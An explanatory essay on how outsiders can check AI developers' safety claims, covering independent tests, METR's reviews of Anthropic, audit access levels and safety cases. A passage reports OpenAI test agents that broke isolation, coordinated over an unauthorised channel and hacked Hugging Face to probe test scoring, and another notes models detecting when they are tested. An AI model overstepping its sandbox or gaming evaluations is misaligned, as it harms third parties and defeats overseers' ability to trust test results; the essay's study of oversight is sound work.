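A developer's unexplained assurance is evidence only that the developer has some evidence, which is how Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology* describes testimony in general. Listeners who have only the assurance therefore have to judge the developer. If the developer publishes its evidence, listeners who can understand it can judge the evidence instead, and the developer's reputation matters less.

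Suppose a vendor gives a hospital the anonymised records it used to test its score, along with the analysis code. The hospital's statisticians run the code and find that the score caught 80% of cases. Whether the vendor has a good or bad reputation now hardly matters, since the result would be 80% either way. Statisticians say that the evidence screens off the source, meaning that once someone knows the evidence, learning who supplied it does not change the probability that the claim is true.

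A vendor's assurance usually adds some evidence even after a hospital has checked its records. A vendor with years of experience may know about problems that do not appear in its files, and part of its judgment may be hard to write down. Its reputation for candour also matters, because even a hospital that has rerun every calculation relies on the vendor's word that the records are genuine and complete.

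Screening also works only for readers who can follow the argument. To a patient, a 200-page safety report may be no more informative than a one-line assurance. The patient can still benefit if someone else reads the report closely and would object if it were wrong. In that case, the developer contributes mainly by publishing something that a critic could refute.

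## What have independent tests of such assurances found?

Epic, the largest supplier of hospital records software in the United States, sells a real sepsis score like the one used as an example so far. Independent researchers tested it and found that it performed much worse than Epic had reported. Other well-known checks have revealed loose wording, favourable test conditions and missing evidence more often than outright lies, and some have confirmed the company's claims.

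### A sepsis model at one hospital

Epic reported in its documents that its sepsis model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In a test published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system.

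At the alert threshold Wong's team studied, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but caught only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 33%. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had also spotted most of the 843 on their own. The model caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The objection is partly fair, since the study covered a single hospital system. But moving the alert threshold, the simplest kind of tuning, would not have raised the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. Raising it would have required changing the model itself, for instance by retraining it on local patients.

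Part of the gap probably arose because the model had learned to detect signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture, which can make its scores look accurate. In 2024 another Michigan team found evidence of this in the original model. When the team counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above other patients 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when the team counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when it counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

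Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it, so the 2021 figures do not describe the current product. By giving this advice, Epic also conceded much of the critics' point, because it implies that the model's accuracy at other hospitals is a poor guide to its accuracy at a new one.

### What "hallucination-free" covered

Judges have fined people for citing cases that AI tools invented. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, advertised that its AI research tool gave "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and its competitor Thomson Reuters claimed that its products avoided the problem. Both companies' tools search a legal database before answering, which should keep the answers close to real sources.

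Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these claims in 2024 with 202 legal questions, some of which contained false premises. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's tool hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool on 33%. GPT-4, a general-purpose model without access to the databases, did so on 43%. The legal tools therefore reduced errors, as the companies said, but did not come close to eliminating them.

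LexisNexis replied that it had promised real citations, not perfect answers. Its linked citations did lead to real documents, so the company could defend the advertisement as literally true. But a lawyer who relies on a real case that does not support the argument is still in trouble, and many customers would have taken "hallucination-free" to rule out that error too.

Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had first tested a product not meant for general legal research. The researchers answered that the company had refused them access to the right one, its Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool made more errors than the first product. The company also said its own tests, which used the kinds of questions customers ask, had found about 90% accuracy. Both results could be right, because the Stanford questions were deliberately hard. But customers could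 not compare the two, because they could read only the researchers' questions and not the company's.

Both publishers have since rebuilt their tools around newer models, so the 2024 error rates are out of date. The disagreement about what counts as a hallucination would also affect any new test.

### One benchmark, two scores

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath with OpenAI's funding, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The two tests differed in several ways:

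| | OpenAI's announcement | Epoch's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A version from before the release | The version customers could use |
| Computing power per problem | Very high for the top score | Probably much lower |
| Problems | Probably an earlier set of 180 | A later set of 290 |
| Score | Just over 25% | About 10% |

Epoch suggested that the gap might come from extra computing power, a better set-up for the model or different problems, and did not accuse OpenAI of lying. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch later found. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use.

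The announcement was therefore accurate, but it described a system that customers never received. People deciding whether to pay for o3 needed the lower figure, which they learned only because Epoch repeated the test on the released model.

Epoch's next major test of an OpenAI model confirmed the company's claim. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it claimed a FrontierMath score of about 26%, and Epoch measured about 25%, well within the margin of error. The confirmation attracted much less attention than the earlier discrepancy had. Newer models have scored far higher.

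### Sound conclusions with weak support

A benchmark score is simple to check, but a company's claim that a model is not dangerous also depends on reasoning from test results to a conclusion about the world. That reasoning may be weak even if every result is accurate.

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that scored AI companies on safety, criticized reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies reported testing their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and concluded that the models were safe enough. Stein-Perlman objected that the models often did well on these tests, and that the companies mostly did not explain why the results still indicated safety. He added that the testers had not got the best performance out of the models, and that the reports gave outsiders too little information to tell how much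 this mattered.

Companies can fairly withhold some details of their argument, because a detailed account of what a model would need to do to be dangerous in biology might help someone cause harm. This doesn't justify withholding the whole argument. Part of the criticism is also out of date, because during 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began treating their leading models as possibly dangerous in biology. Their case for releasing the models then came to depend on safeguards rather than on the claim that the models were too weak to help.

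METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports test Stein-Perlman's argument in more detail, because METR saw evidence that the public did not. For a pilot report on the risk that models might sabotage the company's work, METR (2025) obtained unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. Its questions led to revisions and helped Anthropic notice some internal miscommunications. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence "generally clearly represented".

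METR's next review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. In May, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, its questions were badly framed and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it.

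METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. The miscounted answer was a small error, but a reader of the published summary could not have found it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had given the reviewers the list of survey questions and details of its follow-up with participants.

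These reviews support a narrower version of Stein-Perlman's complaint, which is that the report alone did not give readers enough reason to believe its conclusion. METR checked that conclusion and agreed with it, so the case does not count as a false assurance.

How much reviewers can find depends on what they see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR published it without redactions. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find a gap in its reasoning, but they have little chance of noticing evidence that the company left out.

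### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed?

The same August report covered how fast Anthropic was improving its models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which also read the private version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's statement was true, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.2. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

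The omission matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling driven by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

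METR also conducted its own study of the pace of AI research and development at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and about 15 interviews with staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed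 about 80% of the current acceleration to using AI, but considered that number very uncertain.

In September Anthropic had taken the position that it saw no sustained doubling attributable to AI. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document published with the model that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's finding looks like a contradiction, but Anthropic was judging itself against the threshold in its policy, which is not quite what METR measured:

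| | Anthropic's threshold | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What has to speed up | Progress in AI capabilities overall | Progress on well-specified tasks, mainly as benchmarks measure it |
| Compared with | The pace expected without much help from AI, and the fastest sustained pace seen without it | Anthropic's pace before October 2025 |
| Role of AI | Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling | AI probably explains most of the acceleration today |
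| Evidence | Progress that Anthropic observes or expects | Progress already made, including by unreleased models |

Both concern the pace of progress, not the productivity of individual researchers, so they are close enough to compare. But METR's figure could be right without AI having caused a doubling. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR also noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, comparing with the fastest earlier period, as the policy requires, would give a smaller number.

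The data had also changed. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's September position was therefore defensible at the time, but much closer to the threshold than "no sustained doubling" suggested. The policy does not require AI to have caused the whole doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

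On November 10 Anthropic stated, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In a system card dated the day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the system card covered a single model and the filing concerned the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders cannot check the new claim either.

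Other published figures are much larger than METR's but measure different things. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, based his estimate on Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He estimated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming the code was as good as before.

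Cotra explains how researchers could become so much more productive while progress only doubled. Progress depends on better algorithms and on more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally and output grows with the square root of each, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions, but it shows why a productivity figure cannot confirm or refute a claim about the pace of progress.

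#### Relying on the checker

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's public report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It also refused a small number of METR's requests for data. METR said the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment more than it considered ideal. METR's team had some internal disagreement, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

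Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since METR's main worry was that AI progress might accelerate further. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material it covers.

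Most readers have to take METR's word for its finding, but that word is better evidence than Anthropic's, because METR saw the data, reached its own conclusions, and had previously criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public. METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, as thezvi notes, so the result is unlikely to reflect what they hoped or assumed. However, the finding did not clearly go against Anthropic's interests. Fast progress worries people concerned about safety, but it may attract investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares.

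### Six days at OpenAI

From July 11 to 13, 2026, some of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published an investigation the same day. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but the researchers reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

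Hundreds of agents cooperated through a channel that should not have existed, so OpenAI's safeguards had failed to keep the agents separate as well as to contain them. If only one agent had escaped its test environment, fixing a single fault might have been enough. The investigators' account of the motive also suggests that hiding the answer keys better would not have prevented the attack.

The investigators worked quickly and had limited access. Mother Jones reports that three researchers had two days at OpenAI's offices and then returned twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong and overconfident. Mother Jones's parent company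 is suing OpenAI over copyright, but most of these criticisms come from the investigators themselves.

The message count is probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motive, because a program can count messages, while working out what 700 agents were trying to do takes judgment. The investigation lasted six days, which was long enough to establish that the agents had cooperated, but not to show that nothing similar had happened in OpenAI's other tests.

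OpenAI later announced that METR and three other groups would assess its models and safeguards, though Mother Jones criticised the limits on their access.

### Drug trials and diesel cars

Medicine has a much longer record of comparing companies' evidence with other people's. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, a network that combines the results of medical research. They pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often and reached favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. If half of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about 67% of the industry-sponsored ones would.

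Lundh's team also found that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in industry-sponsored studies than in others. Drug companies can explain favorable results, as with the cancer-drug studies described earlier, by saying that they sponsor products that already look promising, but that does not explain conclusions that go beyond the data.

The sponsored studies' methods were generally no worse by the usual standards, and their blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment) was better. Checking a single trial's methods might therefore reveal nothing wrong. The bias could come from decisions made before the trial, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative, or after it, such as not publishing disappointing results.

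Volkswagen's emissions software is a clearer case of fraud. The company sold its diesel cars in the United States as clean, and they passed the official laboratory tests. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. The council hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet the strict American limits.

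A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW X5, stayed around or below the limit in most conditions. The test therefore supported BMW's claim but undermined Volkswagen's. The BMW result also showed that the engineers' equipment and routes had not caused the high Volkswagen readings.

Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming its cars' high emissions on technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that did not fix the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. Its software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise a laboratory test, and fully turned on the emissions controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the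 software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American penalties.

The engineers found the fraud by measuring the cars in conditions the software did not recognise as a test. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed it, even with an independent tester, because the cars would have passed again. AI models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, so a good result on a familiar safety test may likewise not show how a model behaves outside tests, even if the developer has not tried to cheat.

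### Why famous cases give no base rate

These examples do not show that most company assurances fail when someone checks them, because researchers tend to test claims that already look doubtful, journal and newspaper editors prefer surprising results, and people remember scandals. Few people remember, for example, that BMW took the same test that made Volkswagen's results famous.

Selective testing and reporting can make false assurances seem much more common than they are. Suppose companies make 1,000 assurances, 50 of which are false. Researchers follow up complaints and rumours, so they test 30 of the false assurances and 30 of the true ones. Newspapers then report 24 of the failures and 3 of the confirmations. A reader would see 27 cases, 89% of them failures, although only 5% of the original assurances were false.

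Selection bias can also make the industry as a whole look safer than it is. METR's *Featured Research* page lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations since 2023. Nineteen were partnerships with companies, and three, all of Chinese models, had no company involvement. A list like this includes unremarkable results that no newspaper would report, but companies that let outsiders in may be more confident in their systems than those that refuse.

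Lundh's review comes closer to a fair comparison because it pooled many studies instead of picking out notorious ones. But it compares how often sponsored and unsponsored studies reach favourable conclusions, not how often those conclusions are false. To measure how often AI companies' safety claims are false, someone would have to list the claims made in a given year, choose a random sample, get enough access to test each one, and publish the confirmations along with the failures.

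## What does an independent check involve?

The checks described so far were of different kinds. The Stanford and Yale researchers measured how often legal tools hallucinated, which is an evaluation. Epoch AI tested whether a model's score matched the one OpenAI had announced, which is verification. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were closer to audits, because METR weighed several kinds of evidence and stated a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review among the first AI audits, but place it at the lowest of their four levels.

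An audit normally includes both evaluation and verification, and neither is enough alone. A company's claim to have run 5,000 safety tests can be true even if every test was too easy. A researcher can measure an error rate of 2% without establishing whether that rate is acceptable. An auditor has to compare these findings with a standard, such as a law, industry practice or the company's own policy.

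### One audit from start to finish

A hypothetical company sells hospitals an AI assistant that often suggests a dose when doctors ask about treatments. The company says the assistant "rarely" suggests a dangerous dose, and an auditor agrees to check that claim.

"Rarely" is too vague to check, so the auditor has to restate the claim precisely, as "Fewer than one in 1,000 answers to hospital doctors' questions suggests a dose that a pharmacist would call dangerous." The claim covers one version of the assistant, with its usual safety filter on. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to write down in advance what result would count as a failure. Otherwise an auditor could adjust the standard after seeing the answers.

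The two sides then agree on access. The auditor asks for the assistant with and without its filter, the company's test records and incident reports, and time with its staff. If the company refuses something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

The company's main evidence is a test of 5,000 questions in which its graders found no dangerous doses. If the grades are correct, this is more than enough, since about 3,000 questions without a failure would support the claim with 95% confidence. The auditor picks 300 of the saved answers at random and has other pharmacists regrade them. If the company's graders had overlooked 50 dangerous answers, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If they had overlooked only five, the test would no longer support the claim with 95% confidence,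 but the sample would have only a 27% chance of including any of them.

Reproducing a sample of results is a good way to find careless work, but it often misses rare errors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that auditors can improve their chances of finding them by choosing results that are surprising or close to a safety threshold. The report adds that repeating a test often exposes scoring mistakes, or answers that change with small changes in wording.

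Next the auditor writes 600 new questions that give the patient's weight in pounds, because all of the company's questions used kilograms, and finds 12 dangerous doses in the answers. If a tenth of doctors' real questions use pounds, about one in 500 of all answers will contain a dangerous dose because of those questions alone. In that case the claim is false, even though the company reported its own test honestly.

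Interviews show how far the company follows its written procedures. For example, the policy may require the safety team to approve every release, while an engineer remembers the approval arriving the morning after a launch. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management, but warn that employees may also censor themselves when an outsider is asking.

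The auditor also has to confirm that hospitals are using the system it tested. One way is to send the same questions to both versions and compare the patterns in their answers. The filters, instructions and connected tools have to match too, because the same model can behave differently with a different filter.

Finally, the auditor writes a report. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to state what the audit covered and left out, how confident the auditor is, and the reasoning behind each conclusion. The company may correct factual errors, and the record should include its objections. The auditor should also state when the report's conclusion expires, for instance if the company replaces the model or changes the filter. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse or drop to a lower level automatically when that happens.

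Companies can usually fix problems before the auditor publishes, so a clean report may describe a system that failed at first. This is good for patients, provided the auditor retests with new questions. A company that has seen the original questions could train the assistant to answer those and little else.

### What each kind of access allows an auditor to conclude

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on what the company lets the auditor see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

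| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the outputs | That a failure exists, and how common it is among inputs like those tested |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as how probable the model considered other answers | Where the model came close to failing |
| White-box | Inspect all of the model's internal workings and train it further | Whether a dangerous ability remains beneath the safeguards, with some evidence that particular failures are absent |
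| Outside-the-box | Read code, documents, training data and the company's own test results | How the company built and tested the system, and what it left untested |

With black-box access, an auditor can prove that the assistant sometimes suggests dangerous doses but cannot prove that it never does, because there are too many possible questions to try them all. The auditor can estimate an average error rate, but the estimate applies only to questions like those in the test, and someone trying to make the assistant fail will ask different ones. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

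Grey-box access can reveal near misses. Suppose the assistant correctly recommends 50 milligrams but gives 500 milligrams almost the same probability. A black-box tester would record only the correct answer. An auditor with grey-box access could also see the probabilities, and so would know where to look for wrong answers.

White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. The auditor can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and so move step by step towards inputs that cause a failure. Some of these inputs look like gibberish, and a human tester is very unlikely to think of them.

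Further training can show whether a model has lost a dangerous ability or only learned not to display it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed the safety measures built into language models. This matters most if customers can retrain the model or a thief could steal it.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues take the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for flattery, while a white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal activity differs between self-described conservatives and liberals. If it doesn't differ, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the two groups. But Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect, and nobody had thoroughly analysed a large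 model when they wrote.

An auditor with complete access to a model still learns little about the company that developed it. Inspecting every number inside the medical assistant would not reveal that the company tested it only with patient weights in kilograms, but the auditor could learn this from the test records in minutes.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing should be the minimum for any audit, because it works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves. This is compatible with Casper's argument, since black-box testing can be necessary without being sufficient. An auditor who studied only the model's internals could miss a faulty filter that every customer encounters.

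Most outside evaluators still had only black-box access in December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. Companies worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the company's own servers without copying the model, or having them work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. The risk of leaks therefore justifies careful controls on access but is a weak reason to refuse it.

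### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can report that they "found no serious problems" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much confidence such a conclusion deserves. The costs in the table are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Typical methods | When feasible |
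|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests; interviews with key staff | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; safety documents, incident records and samples of logs | Reproducing company tests; matching the audited model to the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 |
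| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything at level 3, plus hardware and tamper-evident records | Unannounced inspections; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

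Audits at levels 1 and 2 can detect errors but are unlikely to detect deliberate deception. At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's formal statements at face value. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, but assumes the samples are representative and the company is not trying to deceive anyone. If the assistant's maker secretly ran a version without the filter for one large customer, an auditor at either level would probably miss it. An auditor at level 3 should catch most concealment, but only level 4 is meant to withstand a well-funded company that takes every opportunity to cheat.

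Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Neither level would satisfy someone who thinks the companies are lying. But a level 2 audit can still expose negligence and the selective reporting of good results, which may cause more false assurances than lying does.

Actual checks do not always fit one level. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic resembled level 2 in its length and its use of staff interviews, but it addressed a single question.

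### When a correct finding misleads

An auditor can be right about everything in the audit and still give readers the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that someone has treated a part as if it represented the whole. They describe four kinds, illustrated here with the medical assistant:

- **Portfolio blindness** comes from auditing only the most visible product. The auditor approves the assistant that hospitals buy, but the company has also built a version for an insurer with the dose filter switched off.
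- **Configuration drift** happens when the settings around a model change. A month after the audit, doctors complain about too many warnings and the company makes the filter less sensitive. The model is the same, but the audit no longer describes the product.
- **Non-compositional safety** means that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. The assistant correctly gives the total dose for a day, and the hospital's ordering software correctly carries out the orders it receives. But the software treats the figure as a single dose to give four times a day, so the patient gets four times too much.
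- **Boundary mismatch** is a security problem. The company protects the website where doctors log in but keeps the model on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copies the model can run it without any filter.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the company as a whole. This is right for risks to the public, such as the theft of a dangerous model. A hospital deciding whether to use the assistant has a narrower question, and a careful audit of that product could answer most of it for less money. The hospital would still need to know how the assistant works with its own ordering software, which an audit of the developer alone would not cover.

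### Reviewing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer explains why the test results together show that the system is safe enough, rather than only submitting them, and a reviewer looks for gaps in the explanation.

The assistant's safety case might have three steps. The model suggests a dangerous dose in one of every 1,000 answers, the filter catches 90% of those doses, and hospital pharmacists catch 90% of the rest. Multiplying the model's error rate by the two 10% miss rates gives one dangerous dose reaching a patient in every 100,000 answers.

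Each figure could be accurate and the conclusion still wrong, because multiplying them is valid only if pharmacists catch the errors that get past the filter as often as they catch others. The filter may mostly miss errors involving unusual drugs, which pharmacists also know less well. If pharmacists catch only 20% of the remaining errors, a dangerous dose reaches a patient once in every 12,500 answers, eight times as often as first calculated. A good reviewer would ask for evidence of how often pharmacists catch the errors the filter misses.

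The Frontier Model Forum lists other common flaws in such arguments. Developers may treat a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none, or set aside results that don't fit their argument. They may also use circular arguments, or underestimate how capable attackers are. The Forum also notes that documents describe how a system should work, so a reviewer who only reads them may not learn how it works in practice.

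#### The Nimrod aircraft

Other industries have long used safety cases, and some of those cases have failed badly. On 2 September 2006 a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, as Haddon-Cave records in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his official inquiry.

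The Haddon-Cave inquiry called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Because the aircraft had flown for 30 years, the people involved assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

He gave more detail in a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel ran close to very hot pipes. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft did not help write the safety case, and few knew it existed. Officials approved it during a slide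 presentation.

Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. The people who wrote them set out to argue that the equipment was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be, and auditors tended to check the process and not the substance. He quoted a former railway inspector who had told an earlier inquiry that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice.

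Having an independent adviser did not prevent any of this, so independence alone does not make a review effective. A reviewer also has to be willing to ask whether the conclusion is true, and to talk to people who know how the system behaves in use. For the medical assistant, those people would include the pharmacists who correct its mistakes.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, giving front-line staff a major role in them and no longer outsourcing their preparation to industry. These recommendations are compatible with outside checks, because the people who know a system best should explain its risks and someone else should try to prove them wrong.

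### What the industry accepts

The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessments but describes a more limited role for them than Brundage and colleagues do. It lists three uses for them: confirming a developer's work, testing the same claim by different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. It says outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but not replace it, and that assessors should receive only the information they need.

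Internal teams know their systems better, and few outside groups have the skills to test for risks such as biological weapons. But the Forum would let the developer decide when an outside assessment is appropriate and how deep it should go, so a company could invite assessors to examine only its strongest evidence. Supplying expertise also differs from the other uses of outside assessment the Forum describes, because a biologist who helps a company design its tests improves the company's assurance but doesn't check it.

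Homewood and colleagues, several of them from the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose compliance reviews, which require less of the reviewer. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company is following its own safety framework, which sets out how it would manage severe risks. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by May 2025. Homewood and colleagues treat a framework's adequacy, meaning whether it is good enough, as a separate question.

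Independent checks can vary widely in thoroughness. In the minimal version, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical experts also examine internal procedures and the systems themselves every 12 months. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

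Outsiders learn very little from the minimal version, because a company that failed its review could make the same announcement. The thorough version would be much better evidence, but even a perfect result would show only that the company had kept its own rules. Vague rules are easier to keep than strict ones, so the public also needs reviews of whether the rules are adequate.

Reviews can also do harm. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to access customer data belonging to the bank Capital One. They also warn that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security, as the Nimrod safety case did.

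### What a passed check leaves open

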